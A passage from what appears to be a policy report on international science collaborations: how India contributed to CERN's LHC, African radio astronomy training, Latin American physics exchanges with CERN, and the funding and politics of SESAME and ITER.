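At first, every tested magnet went into storage until CERN's experts had time to judge it, and the hall filled with waiting magnets. CERN then split the decision on each magnet into two levels and let the operation team make the first judgement at any hour, as Chohan, Hemelsoet and colleagues describe in *LHC Magnet Tests*, a paper with about thirty Indian co-authors. The team applied fixed rules to a one-page summary of the results, and either sent the magnet on for further preparation or set it aside for repair or retesting.

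CERN's Magnet Evaluation Board, made up of accelerator physicists, engineers and magnet specialists, made the final decision on accepting each magnet and chose its place in the tunnel. The Board discussed superconducting magnets only after their cold tests and had to hold back fewer than 5 per cent of the magnets it considered, so it relied heavily on the operation team's results. However, the Indian institutions appear to have had no seat on the Board. All 24 people who signed its report, Bestmann, Bottura and colleagues' *Magnet Acceptance and Allocation at the LHC Magnet Evaluation Board*, gave CERN as their address.

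### What a month of labour was worth

A separate agreement shows how India and CERN could price people's time. In 2002 India agreed to write software for the worldwide network of computing centres that receives the LHC's data. CERN's *Protocol to the 1991 Co-Operation Agreement between the Department of Atomic Energy* (2002) values this contribution at CHF 7.5 million, and Sahni puts it at 600 person-months. That works out to CHF 12,500 per person-month, or CHF 150,000 per person-year.

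Indian programmers built a tool for monitoring the grid's performance and another for tracking software problems, among other things. They completed the 600 months, and the two sides extended the agreement to the end of 2010.

At the same rate, the 100 person-years of magnet testing would be worth CHF 15 million, about a third of Sahni's total of 43 million. This is only an illustration, since the joint committee may have priced the testing differently. But any monthly rate would give a team less credit for finding a faster way to do the job, while a country that delivers a power supply gets the same credit however quickly it makes it. The two-quench rule saved hours of work on many magnets, and a monthly rate would have given India no extra credit for it.

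### What India gained at home

Some of what India gained was equipment. CERN shipped surplus LEP equipment to Indian laboratories, including an accelerating unit that the Department of Atomic Energy planned to use for an electron accelerator. The Indore centre developed an automatic coil-winding machine for the corrector magnets and passed it to industry. The centre also built a plant that could test 16 of these magnets a day at low temperature.

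The engineers who went to CERN returned to their old jobs with experience of a much larger project. One of them, Sampathkumar Raghunathan, said he had learned the value of templates, documentation and foresight "in a big job like this". Each engineer could ask for a contact at CERN who worked in the same field.

According to the briefing published by Core Sector Communique, international projects such as FAIR, an accelerator centre in Germany, approached India because of its work on the LHC, and India had 150 to 200 scientists and research students in experimental particle physics by 2012. But the organisers of a meeting to showcase India's contributions had reason to present them favourably, and nobody knows how much the field would have grown without the LHC. CERN also signed another agreement with India, which is firmer evidence that it was satisfied. The agreement covered up to CHF 5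 million of work on later accelerators and included a fund that worked in the same way.

Indian companies got orders from their own government's laboratories, but they could not compete for CERN's contracts until India became an associate member, as Business Standard reported.

India also started with advantages that few less-resourced countries have: accelerator laboratories, an electronics manufacturer under the Department of Atomic Energy, and enough engineers to spare a new group for a year at a time. A country with only ten such engineers could have supplied some of the test team, but not all of it.

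### The four questions

The Indian government told Parliament that its one-time contribution during construction was about 1.46 billion rupees (Lok Sabha, *India's Role in CERN Project in Switzerland*, 2014). That was roughly CHF 40 to 50 million at the exchange rates of the period. The answer doesn't separate what India spent from the value that the committee assigned, so the actual cost to India is unclear. Since construction ended, India has also paid running costs, which the government put at 300 million rupees a year in 2014. These cover its share of CMS and ALICE, upgrades to the experiments, and grid computing.

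Indian engineers in SM18 had the full test history of the magnets, including the failures, and Indian institutes in CMS and ALICE saw those experiments' data. CERN made India an observer in 2002 in recognition of its work on the LHC, so India also received Council documents.

The LHC could not run without tested magnets, and in 2002 CERN had no team other than India's ready to test them. This probably made India's testers harder to replace than its corrector magnets, which European firms also made.

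India shared control of the committee that chose its contributions and set their value, and it set the terms on which its engineers went to CERN. Those engineers decided the order of the tests and made the first judgement on each magnet, under rules that CERN's experts had approved. India had no vote on the LHC's budget, design or schedule, and as an observer, it had no part in the CERN Council's decisions.

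## Training and twinning: radio astronomy in Africa and exchanges with Latin America

India could send CERN ninety engineers because it already employed them, but a country with no specialists has to train some first. From 2005 onwards, South Africa and Britain trained radio astronomers from eight African countries with little astronomy, and the European Union paid for Latin American particle physicists to work at CERN. The organisers counted the people they trained and the months they paid for, but published much less about where those people went afterwards.

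### South Africa and its eight partners

The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) is a radio telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia. Computers will combine the signals from its many antennas so that they work as one instrument. South Africa is both a host and a member of the SKA Observatory (SKAO), the intergovernmental organisation that runs the project. The African partner countries are Botswana, Ghana, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia and Zambia, which hope to host outlying dishes later. When the observatory announced a new African training programme, its partners were still exploring whether to place dishes on the continent beyond the main site (SKAO, 2024). None of the eight countries was a member of the observatory, so none had a vote in its council.

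The South African Radio Astronomy Observatory (SARAO), which runs the country's part of the project, has funded students since 2005. By 2018 it had spent about 455 million rand on 1,054 of them, according to GroundUp's *How the SKA is helping South Africa*. That is about 430,000 rand each. Of the grants, 802 went to South Africans, 176 to students from other African countries, and 76 to students from elsewhere. SARAO also trained 84 electricians, fitters and other technicians in Carnarvon, a town near the telescope site. SKAO's *Team SKA* gives a later total of more than 1,800 grants, including some for university posts.

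Down To Earth's *Square Kilometre Array Radio Telescope Project helping build space science capacity* reports that 80 to 90 per cent of the students completed their degrees, and that the number of astronomy specialists in South Africa rose from fewer than five to more than 200 after 2017. The starting figure is hard to believe because a separate South African master's programme had been training students in astronomy and space science since 2000, and had trained hundreds by 2018 (*Development in Astronomy and Space Science in Africa*, 2018).

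There is no public figure for how many grant holders stayed in astronomy or in Africa. SARAO commissioned South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council to trace the jobs and locations of 170 former grant holders. *SARAO postgraduate and post-doctoral alumni tracer study* (Juan, Winnaar and colleagues, 2020) went to SARAO, but the council's public repository holds only a summary of the task, without results.

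Some students probably dropped out for reasons unrelated to astronomy. One possible reason is late funding, which students without savings may not be able to wait for. In *Report on postgraduate student funding in astronomy in South Africa*, a draft for the country's astronomy institutions, de Boer, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) found that only three of 63 students who answered a survey had received their money in January or February, around the start of the academic year.

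Few of the students who now work with South African telescope data are based elsewhere in Africa. *Empowering the Next Generation*, from IDIA, a South African institute for data-intensive astronomy, counts 360 astronomy students who used the institute's computing facility between 2018 and 2024. Ten were at institutions in other African countries and 107 were on other continents. Students are classified by university, so a Kenyan studying in Cape Town is counted as South African.

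### The DARA training scheme

Melvin Hoare of the University of Leeds started Development in Africa with Radio Astronomy (DARA) in 2015 for the eight partner countries. It takes about ten graduates, mostly in physics, from each country every year. They study astrophysics, radio technology, observing and data analysis, partly at home and partly at South Africa's Hartebeesthoek observatory. Some then go on to a master's degree or a PhD, often in Britain.

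Britain paid for nearly all of the scheme. BEIS's *Partner Country Case Study* (2022), an evaluation for the British business ministry, lists £3.79 million from the UK and £0.15 million from South Africa for 2015 to 2021. South Africa therefore contributed about 4 per cent, although the fund behind the scheme expected partners to match British money. The evaluation counted more than 250 trainees, at a cost of roughly £16,000 each.

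Taylor reports in *African training project DARA gets major funding boost* that by 2024 DARA had trained 326 people, of whom 26 had earned research master's degrees and nine had earned PhDs through the programme. A sister project in data science added 17 master's degrees and four PhDs. Nine PhDs in about ten years is roughly one for each partner country, too few to staff a university department in any of them. Hoare said the project was "only halfway through the real vision".

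Several of the PhD graduates teach at African universities, including Willice Obonyo at the Technical University of Kenya. Emmanuel Bempong-Manful, a Ghanaian among the first DARA graduates, supports a network of British telescopes from Jodrell Bank in England. Space in Africa's *A Space Science Project in Africa is Opening up New Horizons* reported earlier that 31 of 264 trainees were studying for funded master's degrees or PhDs, and that most of the PhD students had jobs or job offers to return to. DARA doesn't appear to have published a full count of who stayed.

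### The telescope at Kuntunse

Ghana built a 32-metre dish at Kuntunse, near Accra, in 1981 to carry international telephone and data traffic by satellite. Fibre-optic cables made it obsolete in the early 2000s. Michael Gaylard, then director of Hartebeesthoek, had the idea of turning such dishes into telescopes and searched for them on Google Maps, as Physics World's *The accidental astronomer* recounts. In 2011 Ghanaian and South African institutions chose the Kuntunse dish for conversion. Engineers have since fitted it with radio receivers, more precise pointing equipment and an atomic clock.

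The clock is there because the dish would be most valuable as part of a network. In very long baseline interferometry (VLBI), telescopes thousands of kilometres apart observe the same object at the same moment and record its signal against atomic clocks. A central computer then aligns the recordings and combines them. The smallest angle that an instrument can resolve is roughly

θ ≈ λ / D

where λ is the wavelength, and D is the diameter of a single dish or the distance between two linked ones. Kuntunse is about 4,500 km from Hartebeesthoek, so together they could resolve detail about 140,000 times finer than Kuntunse can alone. The site also lies between the telescopes of Europe and those of southern Africa, and links of intermediate length make the network's images more accurate.

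The dish passed its first VLBI test in 2017, with telescopes in Italy, Spain, Russia and South Africa. Ghana's president and South Africa's science minister launched it that August, according to the South African government's *SA-Ghana collaboration expands radio astronomy skills in Africa*.

More than eight years later, the Kuntunse dish worked as a single telescope but had not joined a network for regular observations. *The Ghana Radio Astronomy Observatory* (Proven-Adzri, Imara and colleagues, 2026) describes observations of a pulsar and of radio emission from methanol around young stars, the latter as recent as March 2025. An upgrade was about 98 per cent complete, the new receiver worked with minor faults, and the team planned a second VLBI test for the end of 2025. The abstract calls the dish an "operational node" of the African VLBI Network, but the body treats that network as a future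 one. *Characterisation of the Kuntunse single dish telescope* (Woode, Proven-Adzri and Ansah Narh, 2025) likewise describes the dish as being in its final commissioning phase. The causes of delay included the pandemic, the old dish's imprecise pointing and a shortage of local technical skills.

That shortage has eased. DARA, SARAO and the University of California, Santa Cruz have trained engineers and scientists who now help run the observatory. Benedicta Woode, who leads the telescope's scientific commissioning, also teaches for DARA. The lead software engineer still works for SARAO in South Africa.

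The African VLBI Network had identified 26 disused dishes in 19 countries. In 2017 the plan was to convert dishes in Zambia, Madagascar and Kenya after Ghana's dish at Kuntunse, which still appears to be the only converted one in operation. SARAO now plans to provide smaller dishes for training, according to *The DARA project* by UHI, one of the scheme's British universities. Most of the partner countries therefore have people trained for large telescopes but no large telescope of their own.

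### HELEN and EPLANET

Latin America had particle physicists long before the European exchanges began, but its experimental groups worked mostly with US laboratories. In 2003, three physicists with ties to CERN concluded that the main obstacle keeping these groups from the LHC was a lack of steady travel funding. The three obtained a grant from an EU programme for academic exchange with Latin America and set up HELEN, the High Energy Physics Latin-American-European Network.

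HELEN ran from 2005 to 2009 and linked 22 universities in eight Latin American countries with 16 European universities, CERN, and the Pierre Auger Observatory, a cosmic-ray detector in Argentina. One of its founders wrote in *Latin America comes to CERN* (CERN Courier, 2014) that the programme paid for 1,596 person-months of visits and cost €3.0 million, of which the EU provided €2.7 million. That comes to about €1,900 per person-month. Most visitors travelled to Europe, but some went the other way, including CMS physicists who helped set up computing centres in Brazil to process the experiment's data.

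Its successor, EPLANET, ran from 2011 to 2016. The plan, described in CERN's *EPLANET*, was for 1,203 months of visits to Europe and 600 to Latin America. Visits totalled close to 1,500 months, about five-sixths of the plan, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Junior researchers stayed for two to twelve months and senior ones for one or two.

EPLANET covered only Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Colombia, Peru and Venezuela had belonged to HELEN but had no science and technology agreement with the European Commission, so the new funding rules excluded them. CERN paid for a few grants to keep scientists from these three countries involved.

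#### What the groups did next

Groups from Latin America joined the LHC experiments. *Why should the U.S. care about high energy physics in Africa* (2022) reports that Chile had no experimental particle physics before 2007, when it joined ATLAS. Several Chilean groups have formed since and make detector components. During EPLANET, Colombia took part in ATLAS and CMS, Peru in ALICE, and Venezuela in ATLAS. HELEN's founder credits the exchanges with making this "full participation" possible. The exchanges surely helped, but the LHC was also about to start, and it attracted physicists from countries without such a scheme.

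Governments followed more slowly. Brazil became an associate member of CERN in 2024 and Chile signed its agreement in 2025, eight or nine years after EPLANET ended. Argentina, Mexico, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela have not become associates. Paying for physicists' visits can produce a group capable of joining an experiment, but associate membership needs a government willing to pay for it.

### What distinguishes twinning from a course

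Short courses reach places that larger schemes don't. Physics Without Frontiers, a programme of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, sends volunteers to teach students in dozens of countries, including Afghanistan and Lesotho. More than 650 of its students have gone on to further study with its mentoring (Shaw, 2025, *Physics Without Frontiers*). But a physicist who returns home from a course often has no colleague in the subject, no equipment and no commitment of further help from the teachers. Twinning tries to provide all three through four features, which the schemes described here had to different degrees.

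| Feature | DARA | HELEN and EPLANET |
|---|---|---|
| Named partners | British and South African universities, with a representative in each partner country | Listed institutions on both sides; in HELEN, one contact person at each |
| Joint tasks | Commissioning the telescope in Ghana; little comparable elsewhere | LHC experiments and the Pierre Auger Observatory |
| Posts to return to | No funded postdoctoral posts in partner countries until the phase that began in 2024 | Most visitors came from universities that already had physics groups |
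| Several years of money | 2015 to 2021, then 2024 to 2027 | 2005 to 2009, then 2011 to 2016 |

HELEN's contact people mattered because somebody at each university had to choose the students, find them supervisors in Europe and arrange for them to continue their work when they returned. Maiani (2005), in *HELEN network unites Europe and Latin America*, adds that about 15 per cent of the budget was for professors' visits, partly to oversee students and start new collaborations.

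A joint task gives the stronger partner its own reason to continue. CMS needed computing capacity, so its physicists had a stake in the Brazilian centres working. DARA had such a task in Ghana, where there was a telescope to commission, but trainees from Mozambique went home to a country without one. The BEIS evaluators found that countries that had some radio astronomy equipment, or were due to get some, tended to send more students.

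DARA's current phase has £6.5 million to train another 225 people and pay for postdoctoral fellows at African institutions. The University of Leeds' *Space Science for Development* gives the goal as a lasting research group in each partner country. But the phase lasts only three years and a PhD takes at least that long, so a student who starts one in the second year will finish after the money runs out, unless somebody renews the grant.

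### What the evaluations can establish

The consultants who evaluated British-funded science in South Africa for BEIS read project documents and interviewed 39 people about three projects, including DARA. The interviewees included funders, grant holders and British officials, many of whom had an interest in the funding continuing. The consultants warned against generalising from the results. Their method can show how DARA worked and what participants valued or disliked. Students described DARA as the route to their research posts, and organisers estimated that other sources would have provided only about £100,000.

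A broader review, *What works in international R&I collaboration* (O'Sullivan, Lopez Gomez and colleagues, 2023), has similar limits. The review, done for the British government, found 153 potentially relevant studies of research partnerships and examined 34 in detail. Most concerned programmes that Britain paid for from its aid budget. The studies measured too many different things to combine into one number, so the reviewers compared the findings in words. They found strong potential for individual researchers to gain skills and contacts, but noted that partners in poorer countries did not always benefit as much as those in richer ones. They associated success with mentoring, secondments, alumni networks and joint design of the research, which resemble twinning.

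We can't tell from either study how many trainees would have become researchers anyway. DARA chooses physics graduates who want to be astronomers. Bempong-Manful believes that his career is "100% down to DARA", but he had been writing to university departments all over the world before the scheme began. He may be right, though someone that determined might have found another way in. It is also hard to tell how much DARA did for whole countries, because African astronomy would probably have grown somewhat without it when South Africa built large telescopes.

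A comparison group would help separate these effects, and training schemes often create one by accident. The African School of Physics, a course held every two years, receives more than 400 applications. It typically selects about a quarter of the applicants but can afford to admit fewer than a fifth. The students it selected but could not fund are probably much like those who attended. If the organisers traced both groups five years later, the difference between them would be a fair estimate of the school's effect. Each edition might leave only twenty or thirty selected students without funding, so the estimate would have to combine several editions.

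### Emigration, lost grants and minor tasks

The most common objection to training schemes is that the people they train leave. The BEIS evaluators found that several DARA students had moved to Britain for PhDs and saw better prospects there than in Africa, and called this a "brain gain" for Britain. In Latin America, many particle physicists who earn doctorates abroad stay there because there are too few posts at home. Small countries lose experimentalists in particular, because theorists can work almost anywhere.

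The sources give no emigration rate for any of these schemes, so the replies rest on examples. *Development in Astronomy and Space Science in Africa* reports that many foreign graduates of the South African master's programme went home and helped build a network of African astronomers. DARA's new fellowships should make returning easier. People who leave can also help their home country. Costa Rica signed a cooperation agreement with CERN in 2014, but the plan stalled for lack of staff and expertise. Three Costa Rican PhD students later revived it, and by 2022 a group was applying to join LHCb, which would accept contributions in kind.

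When a whole economy fails, no fellowship scheme is likely to be large enough to stop academics from leaving. Shaw reports that Venezuela's major universities have lost around 45 per cent of their academic staff. Physics Without Frontiers supported 14 fellows there in 2020 and 2021 to keep them in the country.

The second danger, that a partnership collapses when its grant ends, is better documented. In 2020 South Africa cut its science budget by 16 per cent, making it harder to pay its share of joint projects. Britain was planning aid cuts that would "severely curtail" DARA, according to the STFC Astronomy Advisory Panel's *UK Astronomy Science and Technology Roadmap* (2023). The scheme survived because a different British fund took it over. HELEN's network went nearly two years without a successor, and three countries then lost their EU funding because of an eligibility rule.

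Yet the Latin American groups outlasted the exchanges. By the time their grants ended, they had joined experiments whose other members depended on them for shifts and equipment. The exchanges also served as a model for *LA-CoNGA physics* (2022), a later master's programme. DARA's trainees have less to rely on, except in Ghana, where the observatory belongs to a government institute with its own staff.

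Some poorer partners also complain that they get the less important work. South African grant holders told the BEIS evaluators that some calls for proposals assumed an experienced British researcher would bring the expertise and a South African would supply data. Their complaint was about the British fund as a whole, and the evaluators found that responsibilities in DARA were well shared. Kuntunse is a stronger counterexample. Ghanaian scientists lead its commissioning and write the papers about it. They can also schedule their own observations, which a student working on someone else's telescope cannot do.

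### The four questions

South Africa paid for its bursaries and its share of the SKA, but only a small part of DARA. Ghana provided a dish, a site and a government institute to run them. The EU paid for 90 per cent of HELEN, and the Latin American universities mainly contributed their physicists' time. They contributed more once they joined experiments and took on the usual fees and duties.

Ghana has access to all the data its own telescope records, and outsiders need the observatory's permission to use it. The other African partners mainly have access to the data their students can get through South African and British universities. Latin American groups in LHC experiments see the data before publication, like all member institutes.

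Colleagues in those experiments rely on the Latin American groups' work, but nobody yet relies on Kuntunse in the same way because it does not regularly observe with other telescopes. If it starts doing so, the European network would have trouble replacing it, since a telescope elsewhere would be at different distances and angles from the others.

South Africa votes in the SKA Observatory's council. Ghana decides how to use its own dish but, like the other seven partners, has no vote on the SKA. The Latin American institutes vote on their experiments' boards, but none of their countries has a vote in CERN's Council, not even Brazil and Chile, which pay to be associate members.

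## Two shared projects under strain: SESAME and ITER

CERN could manage without any one of its small partners. SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, had no rich member to cover unpaid bills, and some of its members are enemies. ITER, a fusion reactor in France, has rich members, but each makes parts the others need.

### How SESAME came together

SESAME is a synchrotron light source. Electrons circulate in a ring 133 metres around and give off intense light, much of it X-rays, where magnets bend their path. Channels called beamlines carry the light to experiments on materials such as battery components and papyrus. Its owners are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye.

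SESAME grew out of a 1997 suggestion by two physicists, Herman Winick and Gus Voss, to give the Middle East BESSY I, a synchrotron in Berlin that was about to close. Germany agreed, provided somebody else paid to dismantle and ship it, according to *SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025), a portrait of the laboratory by people who work for it or for CERN. Jordan beat five other countries to host the laboratory, and provided the land and the building. Its king guaranteed that scientists from anywhere in the world would have access. Herwig Schopper, the first president of SESAME's Council, told Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017) that no other country could have met those conditions.

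The founders soon decided that the German machine was too weak to be the main ring. Its parts now give the electrons their first acceleration, and a new, more powerful ring accelerates them the rest of the way. The members didn't have the money for the new ring, and the project was $19 million short when the building opened in November 2008, according to *Middle East's synchrotron runs short of funds*.

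In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each promised $5 million. The promises persuaded the European Union to add €5 million for the ring's magnets, which it paid to CERN. CERN completed the design with SESAME's staff, and managed the construction of parts from many countries. Llewellyn-Smith, then president of the Council, listed where they came from:

| Part of the ring | Where it was made |
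|---|---|
| Bending magnets | United Kingdom |
| Focusing magnets | Spain and Türkiye |
| Correcting magnets | Cyprus and Pakistan, with coils from France |
| Vacuum chambers | Germany |
| Supporting girders | Spain |
| Power supplies and controllers | Israel, Italy and Switzerland |

CERN assembled the first of the 16 sections of SESAME's ring at its own site in March 2015 and tested it there before anyone installed a magnet in Jordan. SESAME opened in May 2017, and its first users arrived in July 2018.

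Published figures for SESAME's cost rose from $65 million in 2015 to $110 million in 2016, then fell to $90 million in 2017, so they can't all cover the same things. Llewellyn-Smith's $65 million included donated equipment and the members' running costs, but not the staff time that CERN and a French laboratory gave. About $100 million, the figure The World (2018) used, is a reasonable summary. Even the highest estimate is a sixth of the price of the European synchrotron in Grenoble, according to Scientific American's *First Middle Eastern X-Ray Factory Readies for Action*.

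### Unpaid dues and blocked payments

Running SESAME cost $5 million to $6 million a year when it opened. The members' annual dues are supposed to cover staff, power and other operating costs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Split equally, those costs would come to at most $750,000 per member, less than the minimum fee for an associate member of CERN.

Many members still didn't pay everything they owed. In November 2016 the laboratory's director, Khaled Toukan, told Scientific American that only Jordan and Türkiye had fully paid both their dues and their capital contributions. Cyprus had paid nothing towards running costs since its financial crisis in 2011, and Pakistan had paid half its dues for the year.

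Iran's case was different, because it supported the project and kept its seat, but international sanctions stopped it from transferring the money. Llewellyn-Smith wrote in 2015 that Iran could pay neither its dues nor its capital pledge. Toukan said that payment became possible only in January 2016, when the nuclear agreement with Iran lifted many of the sanctions. The United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018. In September 2025, more than thirteen years after Iran made the pledge, Lausi and colleagues reported that it had "not yet been able to fulfill" it.

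The shortage of cash limited what the laboratory could offer. SESAME opened with two beamlines instead of the planned four, and without a cafeteria, for which a committee was trying to raise $32,000. The lack of a cafeteria mattered because the project was meant to bring together scientists from hostile countries. Roy Beck, an Israeli biophysicist on the users' committee, thought that shared coffee had been crucial to CERN's success in reconciling former enemies.

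SESAME found equipment easier to obtain than cash, as donors tend to like giving instruments that carry their names and few want to pay for basic infrastructure. Germany, Switzerland, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU supplied most of the equipment in its first five beamlines. The EU's contribution included a €6 million grant for a beamline that makes three-dimensional X-ray images. Yet the members' plan for 2024 to 2028 still lacked $5.9 million for work classed as critical, including a backup power supply and fire alarm repairs, according to a summary in a collection of SESAME news headed *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026).

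### The electricity bill

SESAME paid $0.36 a kilowatt-hour for electricity in Jordan in 2015, and the price was rising. Its managers could see before the ring started that power might use up much of the budget.

They solved the problem with a solar plant, which started up in February 2019. Jordan gave the laboratory 5 million dinars, about $7 million, for it from EU clean energy funds. Physics Today reported an expected saving of $2 million a year, roughly a third of the operating budget. At the 2015 price, that is the cost of about 5.6 million kilowatt-hours. If the forecast was right, the plant recovered its cost in about three and a half years. It also removed a bill that the members would have had to pay in cash every year, which may have mattered more than the saving, given their payment record.

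### Operating through the conflicts

Political conflict had affected SESAME long before 2023. Bombs killed two Iranian physicists who sat on its Council, and Iran blamed Israel. Beck said some Gulf states stayed out because Israel was a member. Members also found ways to avoid confrontations. When Iran wanted to host a SESAME meeting, the Israeli participants let others know they would not apply to attend.

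The Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza affected SESAME's users more than its synchrotron. Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, cancelled a trip there planned for 8 October. He told the magazine Horizons that he doubted he could persuade his students to go (*Can research bring peace to the Middle East*, 2024). Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist, visited twice in 2023 and once in 2024, and considered money a bigger obstacle than politics. Horizons also approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt, but none would speak publicly.

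Israel and Iran, both SESAME members, went to war in June 2025. They exchanged strikes for twelve days, and 11 Iranian nuclear scientists were among the reported dead, according to EUISS's *Israel and Iran on the brink* (2025). The United States and Israel began another conflict with Iran in 2026, which the United Nations' *From Tragedy to Opportunity, 'New Syria' Is Writing Its Own Story* mentions. Europe's aviation safety agency advised airlines to be cautious in Jordan's airspace for part of that year, then withdrew the advice, according to L'Orient Today's *EU aviation safety agency advises airlines to avoid Iranian, Iraqi and Lebanese airspace*.

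No member left SESAME. ESRF (2026), the synchrotron that hosted the Council's 48th meeting in Grenoble in May 2026, still listed all eight members, including Pakistan, which had said it was inclined to leave. The choice of Grenoble is weak evidence of danger at home, since the Council had also met in Barcelona in 2023. SESAME also gained associate members during these years. CERN reported that Iraq was the first, and Germany signed its agreement on 11 September 2026, according to the Jordanian news site Khaberni (2026).

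SESAME's timetable shows signs of disruption. SESAME had planned to run its next user period from October 2026 to March 2027 (Ankara University, *SESAME call for proposals announcement*, 2025), but the call it later issued listed January to June 2027 (PaN-Training, *SESAME call for proposals*, 2026). The call gives no reason for the change, which could be due to the war, maintenance or a backlog of earlier experiments.

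Demand had been growing until then. The first call drew 55 proposals, and recent rounds before September 2025 drew about 150 each. Reviewers could typically grant beamtime to 50 to 60 per cent of those. These totals show that the laboratory is useful, but they don't measure whether it reconciles anyone. Lausi and colleagues concede that the second aim "remains elusive". Gorfman shared a guest house with an Iranian at SESAME, but he had also worked with Iranians for years in other research groups.

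### Why ITER has so many suppliers

ITER is meant to heat hydrogen to about 150 million degrees and hold it in a magnetic field inside a ring-shaped steel vessel, so that the nuclei fuse and release energy. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU bears five elevenths of the construction cost and each of the others one eleventh.

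The members planned to provide about 90 per cent of this in kind. Each member's domestic agency contracts with manufacturers at home and delivers the components to the ITER Organization, the central body in France that assembles the machine. Every component has a fixed credit value. The member supplying it receives the full credit, whereas India received half at CERN, and keeps any saving or bears any overrun.

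It would have been simpler to let one member make all the magnets and another the whole vessel. But the point of ITER is to learn how to build a fusion power station. A government that supplied only pumps and pipes would have paid a billion euros or more and ended up with no firm that could make the difficult parts. So the members divided the difficult parts themselves:

| Component | Suppliers |
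|---|---|
| Superconductor for the 18 main ring magnets | China, EU, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| The main ring magnets, and one spare | EU (10) and Japan (9), with all the steel cases from Japan |
| Nine sectors of the vacuum vessel | EU (5) and South Korea (4), with shielding inside the walls from India |
| Central magnet | United States, with superconductor from Japan |
| Wall facing the hot gas | China, EU, Russia |

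Every place where two suppliers' parts meet is an interface, and somebody has to agree its dimensions, tolerances and delivery dates. If *n* suppliers each make a part that touches all the others, the number of interfaces between them is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

which is 1 for two suppliers and 21 for seven. Real components don't all touch, but ITER has thousands of them, and some have several makers. To build one of the nine segments of the machine, engineers fit two magnets around a vessel sector with a thermal shield in between. The sector may be Korean, the shield is Korean, the magnets come from Europe or Japan, and the wire in them may have come from a third country.

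### Who paid when the parts did not fit

At ITER, the central organisation was responsible for the design, but the domestic agencies controlled the money and held the contracts. When the central organisation changed a drawing, an agency had to pay its manufacturer for the change, so it had every reason to argue that another party should pay. The factory had to wait in the meantime. An outside management review in 2013, led by the American research manager William Madia, strongly criticised how slowly the project made decisions. Bernard Bigot, who took over as Director-General in 2015, obtained a reserve fund from the members so that he could approve a change and compensate the affected agency.

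The fund could settle disputes over design changes, but some parts didn't match the design. The edges of the first vessel sectors were too far from their specified shape to be welded as planned. In January 2022, partly for this reason, the French nuclear regulator withheld permission for the next stage of assembly. Engineers had also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, where residues from manufacturing had corroded the steel. In 2023 they lifted a finished segment of about 1,200 tonnes back out of the pit for repair. The ITER Organization placed the repair contracts itself, so at least at first all seven members shared the cost through its budget, including those that had made no defective parts.

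### The new schedule, and India's cash

In mid-2024 the ITER Organization presented a new plan, which added about €5 billion to the cost.

| Milestone | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with the intended fuel, deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year slip in the first row exaggerates the delay, because the old plan was to briefly test an incomplete machine in 2025 and then open it up again, whereas the new plan starts with a more complete machine. The four-year slip in the last row is the fairer measure. The division of labour was only part of the cause, since the pandemic and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before also contributed. Repaired segments began returning to the pit in April 2025.

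ITER's exact total cost is unknown because each member pays for its own components and need not reveal what they cost. Estimates usually exceed €20 billion. One eleventh of €20 billion is about €1.8 billion, far beyond what a less-resourced country could pay.

India made the cryostat, a steel container about 30 metres high enclosing the entire machine. In the late 2010s it fell behind on the cash it owed the central organisation, while the Indian company Larsen & Toubro kept working on the cryostat. The United States also held back cash in some years when Congress would not approve it. The cash pays for engineers and assembly in France, and the cryostat is useless without that assembly. But a finance ministry has an obvious reason to cut the cash first, because the money for a cryostat goes to its own country's factories.

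### Contributions that stand alone and contributions that must fit

A contribution is separable if the recipient can check it without needing anyone else's part, and if the rest of the project can work when that contribution is late or defective. SESAME's beamlines are separable. Türkiye is paying for the sixth, the first that a member has built, and will reserve part of the beamline's time for Turkish users. The other five beamlines will still receive light if the sixth fails.

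An ITER vessel sector is an interlocking contribution. Inspectors can measure it at the factory, but they can tell whether it fits only by comparing it with the sectors on either side, and one bad sector holds up assembly of the whole ring. Many large contributions are only partly interlocking. CERN could test each LHC magnet separately, but it needed all of them to complete the ring.

Interlocking parts don't always cause trouble. SESAME's ring worked with magnets, chambers and power supplies from ten countries. It was far smaller and simpler than ITER, which probably explains much of the difference. But CERN also controlled both the design and the EU's money for the magnets, while ITER's central organization controlled only the design. CERN also put a complete section together before the rest went to Jordan.

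The drawback of separable work is that partners can more easily do without the country doing it. Russia's role in ITER is the clearest example of the opposite. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, but Russia remains a full member of ITER, and it delivered one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and replacing Russian parts would have delayed the project by years. Making a part that must fit the rest of the machine therefore helps protect a country's place in the project, but it exposes the other members to the risk that the part won't fit. India's magnet testers at CERN came closer to having both advantages, since CERN could check their results one magnet at a time but had no other team ready to do the tests.

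### The four questions

| | SESAME member | ITER member |
|---|---|---|
| What does it pay? | Annual dues towards a budget of about $6 million, and voluntary capital contributions | One eleventh of construction (the EU five elevenths), mostly as components |
| What does it see? | The results of its own scientists' experiments, if reviewers grant them time | The design and technical know-how of the whole machine |
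| What work do others rely on? | Little beyond Jordan's site; Türkiye's beamline will be an addition | Components that no other member is making |
| What does it decide? | Through the Council, the laboratory's development, use and finances | A seat on the Council, which takes its most important decisions unanimously |

SESAME reverses the terms of associate membership at CERN. Its members have full control, according to EUbusiness, while most of the richer countries that donated the equipment are only observers. The poorer countries therefore have the votes, but for years they could only decide how to use what donors had chosen to give.

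## Monitoring by many countries: the nuclear test ban and the Argentina–Brazil inspectorate

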